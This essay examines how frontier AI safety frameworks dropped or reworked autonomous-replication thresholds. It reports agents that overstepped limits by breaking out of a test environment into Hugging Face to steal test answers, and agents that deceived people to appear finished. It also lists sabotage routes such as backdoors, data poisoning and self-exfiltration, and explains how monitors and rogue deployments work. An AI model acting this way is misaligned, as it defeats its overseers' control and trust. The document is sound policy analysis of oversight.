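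At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight. One of their examples was "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* quotes their statement, which is a political declaration and does not bind governments or companies. Sixteen companies made separate voluntary commitments at the same summit to publish safety frameworks, but they could choose their own thresholds.

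Scientists including Yoshua Bengio went further in the "red lines" statement they agreed in Beijing that year. They wanted no AI system to be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The limit covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to both replication and unapproved research automation. The statement is not legally binding.

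The Fudan researchers were referring to red lines of this kind when they announced that AI had crossed one. Under the Beijing wording, that is debatable. Their agents did the copying themselves, but a person had approved it by telling them to do it, and had assisted by supplying the login and the files. Palisade's agents had less assistance, since they had to gain access to each machine themselves, but they too were following an instruction. The 2026 results come close to crossing a red line about what a system is able to do, but not one about what it does without permission.

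The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is also advisory and does not require testing. It includes AISI's replication results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Bengio and colleagues judged that loss of control would require models to combine several abilities over long periods in the real world, which current systems could not do. They published the report in February 2026, three months before Palisade's results, and used replication scores from models that were already old. Their judgement about the real world may still hold, because Palisade's targets had no active defences.

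Replication had become a rare concern among AI developers even before OpenAI demoted it. In March 2025, METR compared the safety policies of twelve companies and listed only two that named autonomous replication as a threat, those of OpenAI and Magic, which develops AI for coding. Magic's policy gave replication the same standing as cyberattacks, automated AI research and biological weapons, and the company committed to developing detailed tests for all four before deploying frontier coding models. The policy was voluntary, as were the other companies' policies.

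## Whether the change left loss-of-control risks unmeasured

Critics of the change argue that a model could escape human control without crossing a threshold for research automation, for example if it could support and hide itself on the internet but couldn't run a research project.

A hypothetical timeline shows how long such a gap could last. Suppose that models can replicate in the real world once their time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, reaches 40 hours. Suppose also that they can replace an entry-level researcher at 300 hours and a company's whole research staff at 2,000 hours. If time horizons double every three and a half months, as they did from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, models will be able to replicate about 10 months before they can replace the entry-level researcher and about 20 months before they can replace the whole staff. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic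 raised its substitution threshold roughly from the entry-level researcher to the whole staff. In this example, that change doubles the time during which a model could replicate without crossing the threshold.

The gap matters most when a company treats an uncrossed threshold as evidence of safety. Under its current framework, Google accepts the risk from any model that has reached none of the listed levels, reasoning that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. That reasoning depends on how well the list covers the possible risks, though Google promises to keep looking for areas of risk to add.

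### Reactions to the revisions

Anthropic's October 2024 revision drew this criticism on the day it appeared. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman (2024) complained that apart from a parenthetical mention of replication, the policy "says nothing about self-exfiltration, scheming, or control". Self-exfiltration is a model copying its own weights out of its developer's computers. Scheming is pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate, and control means safeguards meant to work even if the model tries to defeat them. Anthropic's 2023 policy had aimed at "containment", which covered both model escape and theft, although Stein-Perlman thought it offered little against escape at ASL-3. The new policy covered only security against theft.

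Another reader objected on a forum that Anthropic had replaced its replication threshold with one for a far more dangerous capability and hadn't properly explained why. The reader found a model that can copy itself worrying enough, and thought one that can do AI research might be catastrophic. A company that waits for research automation before strengthening its safeguards would therefore act later and face a worse threat.

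Raising a threshold is reasonable if the old one would have raised false alarms, and Anthropic's probably would have. The silence about scheming is harder to defend, though an Anthropic researcher, writing in a personal capacity, discussed the risk that same month in *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*. The researcher expected the critical moment to come when AI takes over most safety research from people, and thought that even if a much more capable model eventually seized power, things would probably have gone wrong earlier, with a model of about human ability.

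In one of the researcher's scenarios, a company uses a model to run experiments on whether that same model is misaligned. The model skews the results so that its successors will keep its goals. A replication test would be a poor way to detect this danger. Anthropic did not add a threshold for sabotage to its policy until February 2026.

OpenAI's revision in April 2025 got a more mixed reception. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that several experts praised its "stronger emphasis on emerging threats like autonomous replication". A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also welcomed the research categories but raised the concern that models might undermine safeguards in ways that are hard to notice. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, saw the same change as a demotion. He thought that autonomy was emerging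 quickly and that AISI's RepliBench results, published that month, showed models getting close to replication, so he wanted OpenAI to track both autonomy and replication at the top level.

Both readings are fair. The change gave replication its own definition and came with a promise of more research, but finding that a model could replicate autonomously would no longer halt development.

Mowshowitz also objected to OpenAI's requirement that it identify a plausible path to severe harm before it tracks an ability. The 2023 framework had included a category for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had identified yet. OpenAI removed the category in 2025, so it would have to revise the framework once a new danger became known. Mowshowitz thinks a company is doomed if it defends only against threats it can describe in detail, especially on autonomy.

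His objection is strongest for agents that adapt, because an agent blocked on one route will look for another that its developer may not have considered. But nobody can write a test for an unknown danger, so the old category could be little more than a reminder for OpenAI's staff to keep looking for new dangers.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their models were getting close to it. Replication fits that description reasonably well, since OpenAI demoted it in the same month that AISI found models were improving at many of the steps it requires.

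### What is left of replication without hacking

OpenAI's definition covers only a model that could replicate and cause severe harm "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". A model therefore falls outside the definition if it needs hacking to spread, a pathogen to kill people, or AI research to improve itself.

The rest is mostly fraud, extortion, bribery and paying people to do physical damage. Persuasion could also play a part, because OpenAI no longer includes it anywhere in the framework.

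Suppose each escaped copy of a model makes $10,000 a month from fraud. Then 100,000 copies would steal $12 billion a year, and the police might never get rid of them, but the damage would still be well below the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI counts as severe harm. Stealing $200 billion in a year would take about 1.7 million copies.

The definition concerns what a model could do, so OpenAI could apply it before the thefts happened. But its staff would have to predict whether a population of copies could grow that large before it ran out of victims or the authorities stopped it. They could find out much more easily whether a single copy can pay for itself.

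The exclusion is meant to avoid counting the same ability twice, which is sensible. If a model can spread only by hacking, safeguards against hacking should also stop it from spreading. OpenAI's cybersecurity category also covers part of loss of control. In it, OpenAI warns that a model able to evade sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and monitoring, and to act alone for long periods, could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model internally on a large scale.

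This division of labour works only if it leaves no gap between the categories. To reach High in cybersecurity, a model must be able to automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Suppose a model can do neither, but can break into computers that nobody has maintained for years. OpenAI's wording allows two readings of this case. If OpenAI counts all hacking as a tracked capability, the model falls outside the definition of replication and below the cybersecurity threshold. If OpenAI counts only hacking at the High level, the model could still qualify as a replicator.

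The open models that copied themselves in Palisade's 2026 experiment may be examples. Their targets were undefended, so the results are evidence that the models can spread, but not that they can attack a hardened target.

Each threshold also concerns only one ability, while an agent can use several at once. A model could fund itself through fraud, spread through neglected computers and make small improvements to its own software without being good enough at any of these to cross a threshold.

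### Three invented models

Three hypothetical models show what the change gained and lost. The first is poor at research but good at making money and hacking. The second is excellent at research but has no access to anything outside its developer's computers. The third is openly released and slightly less capable than the most advanced models.

| Model | Replication thresholds of 2023 and 2024 | Thresholds in late 2026 |
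| --- | --- | --- |
| The hacker | Crossed at all three companies | Cybersecurity at OpenAI, and probably at Google |
| The isolated researcher | Might not be crossed | Research automation at all three companies |
| The open model | Might be crossed in tests before release | Possibly none |

A hypothetical AI model earns $6,000 a month from freelance coding and small scams, rents its own servers, and can break into well-defended company networks. When someone asks it to improve a training method, it suggests textbook ideas and misreads the results, so it is far below a threshold for research automation.

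OpenAI would rate the model High for cybersecurity and would have to secure its weights and guard against misuse. The model would probably also reach Google's cybersecurity level, but at that level Google requires safeguards against misuse only before an external release. Google considers measures such as background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. It would have to consider whether the model itself was dangerous inside the company only if the model also reached the separate level for stealth. Anthropic's sabotage threshold would apply if people relied heavily on the model and gave it extensive access to sensitive assets.

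The hacker would therefore get a serious response because of its hacking, but none of these thresholds would require a company to find out whether it could keep copies of itself running for a year. A model that could break into only badly maintained computers might spread just as persistently without crossing any threshold.

Companies rewrote their thresholds to account for a model that could do the work of its company's best research team at about the same cost. The new thresholds are clearly better for this, because such a model could be dangerous even if it failed every replication test.

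The remaining weakness is in what the thresholds require. At the High level for self-improvement, OpenAI's framework lists only security controls, which won't necessarily stop a model doing AI research from tampering with its successor's training data. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI acknowledges risks from misaligned models in several categories but lists safeguards against them as a requirement in only one, cybersecurity. OpenAI's Critical level would halt development, but a model could do a lot of research before reaching it. Google's framework is stronger here because, before a high-risk internal deployment, Google must assess the danger from misalignment and make a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

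The open model is about six months behind the best models. It can install itself on a new machine, make some money, and break into neglected computers. It doesn't cross a research threshold, because the leading companies already have better models, and those haven't automated research either.

If OpenAI wanted to release this model's weights, its framework could require new tests, and the testers would be expected to fine-tune the model as an attacker might. They would test for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for self-improvement, but would not have to test for replication. Google's framework lets the company use less security than the framework recommends if Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Once a model's weights are released, its developer can't monitor the copies or switch them off.

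An open release can also weaken the safeguards on other companies' models. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first conclude that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google also considers what other public models can do when it decides how much protection a model needs.

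### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents behaved rather like the hacker when they left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that they were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

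The dispute that followed was about cybersecurity, not research automation or replication. OpenAI had rated one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cybersecurity. Several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition supported this. But he noted that it requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating in September, to Astra.

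An earlier dispute reveals more about the abilities OpenAI had demoted. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, and outside experts accused the company of skipping the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated.

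Long-range autonomy was only a research category, so it had no threshold of its own, yet it determined whether crossing another threshold had any consequences. In July, the agents reportedly worked on their own for days, and Johnson asked where the safeguards were now.

This is the best evidence that demoting part of the old autonomy category had a practical downside. It doesn't show that a long-range autonomy threshold would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack, and the disputed requirement covers large-scale internal deployment, which may not include a test.

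OpenAI's response went beyond the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It had previously left some training and test runs unmonitored, but now required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol used tools in training or evaluations. This monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

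This rule depends on how capable a model is and what it is doing, so it applies even if nobody has identified the model's most dangerous ability. This partly addresses Mowshowitz's complaint. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* took a similar approach, setting out safeguards by stage, from research to internal and then external use.

### Google's test for stealth

Defenders of the change can also argue that newer assessments examine loss of control more directly than replication tests did. For example, a model reaches Google DeepMind's level for "stealth and situational awareness" if these abilities are strong enough that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

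Once a model reaches this level, Google must periodically assess the danger from misalignment, including in high-risk internal uses. The assessment can consider the model's tendencies, its abilities, and the quality of Google's defences. If the risk from internal use is too high, Google will add safeguards, such as monitoring the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. Google can also accept the risk on the grounds that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies needed to cause the harm.

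This approach has two advantages over a replication test. One assessment can cover several threats, because a misaligned model would need to avoid detection whether it planned to escape, sabotage an experiment or mislead its developer. The approach is also cautious, because Google treats a model as having reached the level unless it can rule out the danger.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't tell what evidence would count. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher called the definition "notably vague" and found it unclear which evaluations would show whether a model meets it, even though this is arguably the most important of the new lower levels to get right. A replication task is narrower, but an outsider can at least check whether the copy works.

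The GovAI researcher presumed that Google had merged misalignment with research automation in April 2026 because the two involve similar threats and safeguards. This is true of the isolated researcher, which could do the most harm by corrupting AI research, but less true of the hacker, which would have to fool banks and cloud companies once it had left. Stealth also matters only when someone is monitoring the model, and a criminal who downloads an open model and tells it to spread won't monitor it for disobedience.

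### Anthropic's sabotage report

Anthropic took a broader approach in a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which METR examined in October 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists nine ways in which a misaligned model could set up a later catastrophe:

- doing deliberately poor work across safety research in general;
- sabotaging particular safety projects;
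- hiding backdoors in code to help future misaligned models;
- poisoning the training data of future models;
- leaking information to harm its developer;
- copying itself out and operating independently;
- running secretly inside the company for a long time;
- sabotaging research at other AI developers;
- sabotaging decisions in major governments.

Only one of these involves the model operating independently outside the company, so a replication test leaves out the rest. Two others concern customers' use of the model, so the report wasn't limited to what happens inside Anthropic.

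Anthropic estimated the risk from each route and made three general arguments that the risk was low. Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, including sabotage that involved the model escaping. It was less convinced by the arguments about hidden reasoning and goals. METR thought a model might learn to keep misaligned goals out of its written reasoning, or to recognise a test without reasoning about it. Either would make Anthropic's behavioural tests less trustworthy. METR still thought significant sabotage was unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

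That was a good reason in 2025, but it was bound to stop holding as models improved. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could probably complete most software tasks that take a person an hour or two. A developer can't argue that such a model is safe because it loses track of its work after half an hour. The argument that a model couldn't survive on its own had also relied on the model being weak, so Anthropic would need new evidence about escape as well as about sabotage inside the company. METR recommended finding ways to put an upper bound on the abilities of models that can do tasks of tens or hundreds of hours.

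The review also shows that an outsider with access can uncover problems that a reader of the finished report could not. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. However, METR's check on the company's answers was limited, because it managed to interview only one employee before publishing.

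### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

A sabotage report by one company doesn't show how the others compare. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored the models.

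METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether these agents could have started a rogue deployment, which it defines as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR considered whether the agents had the means, a motive, and an opportunity to succeed despite the company's safeguards.

On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

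On opportunity, the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of bad behaviour but varied in quality. METR thought monitoring was likely to work because the best models still had to reason in words to do hard tasks. A METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company found weaknesses, but METR judged them very hard for current models to exploit.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The Hugging Face break-in came two months after METR published the report.

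This is the closest successor to the "adaptation" part of autonomous replication. Unlike the older test batteries, it accounted for how a real company would investigate and respond. Its assessment also covers everything a company's agents can do internally, and METR plans to repeat it, so it doesn't depend on a new model release.

Participation was still voluntary. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and each could remove private information about itself. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers can therefore learn something from the conclusion about internal agents at the four companies in general, but very little about which company had the worst problem.

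### Agents outside the developer's systems

The new assessments concentrate on whether a model can defeat its developer. A lasting population of rogue copies outside the developer's computers requires two things, and the chance of it is

chance that the weights get out × chance that the copies then survive

The assessments of stealth, sabotage and rogue deployment mainly help to estimate the chance that a model gets out, while replication tests help to estimate the chance that its copies then survive. If a commercial model's weights had a 1% chance of getting out, and its copies then had a 30% chance of establishing themselves, the overall chance would be 0.3%. If the developer published the same model's weights, the first chance would become 100% and the overall chance would rise to 30%, provided that somebody ran a copy with the aim of having it establish itself.

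A developer that keeps its weights secret can therefore reasonably spend most of its effort on preventing escape. But it shouldn't assume that the survival figure is the same for every model that escapes, because a model clever enough to get past its developer's security would probably also be better than average at surviving outside. For an open model, preventing escape is no longer possible, so only survival is left to test.

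*Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* proposes a war game in which copies of a misaligned model, unable to communicate freely with one another, try to get the model past a simulated company's safety checks. The model wins if the company deploys it or if it copies itself out. According to the paper, a model that failed this game, however well it prepared, could also be ruled out as a threat in several other scenarios. But the game ends when the model escapes, so the result would not show whether the model could pay for a server the following month.

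METR's assessment doesn't include agents run by customers or criminals, so it would miss an agent that spread through ordinary customer accounts. Alibaba, whose open Qwen models copied themselves in Palisade's experiment, did not take part. Anthropic's report covered misaligned models, not people who deliberately tell an agent to spread. Google's stealth level applies to Google's own models. AISI, Palisade and the Fudan researchers have tested survival or parts of it, but none of the three companies has a threshold that the results of these tests would trigger.

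An equivalent of METR's exercise for agents on the open internet would need different participants. AI developers can see their own models and customers, but the companies that rent out servers, process payments and check identities would be the first to see an independent agent's accounts. They would also know how often they catch such accounts and how long that takes, which tests with a simulated bank or cloud company can't measure.
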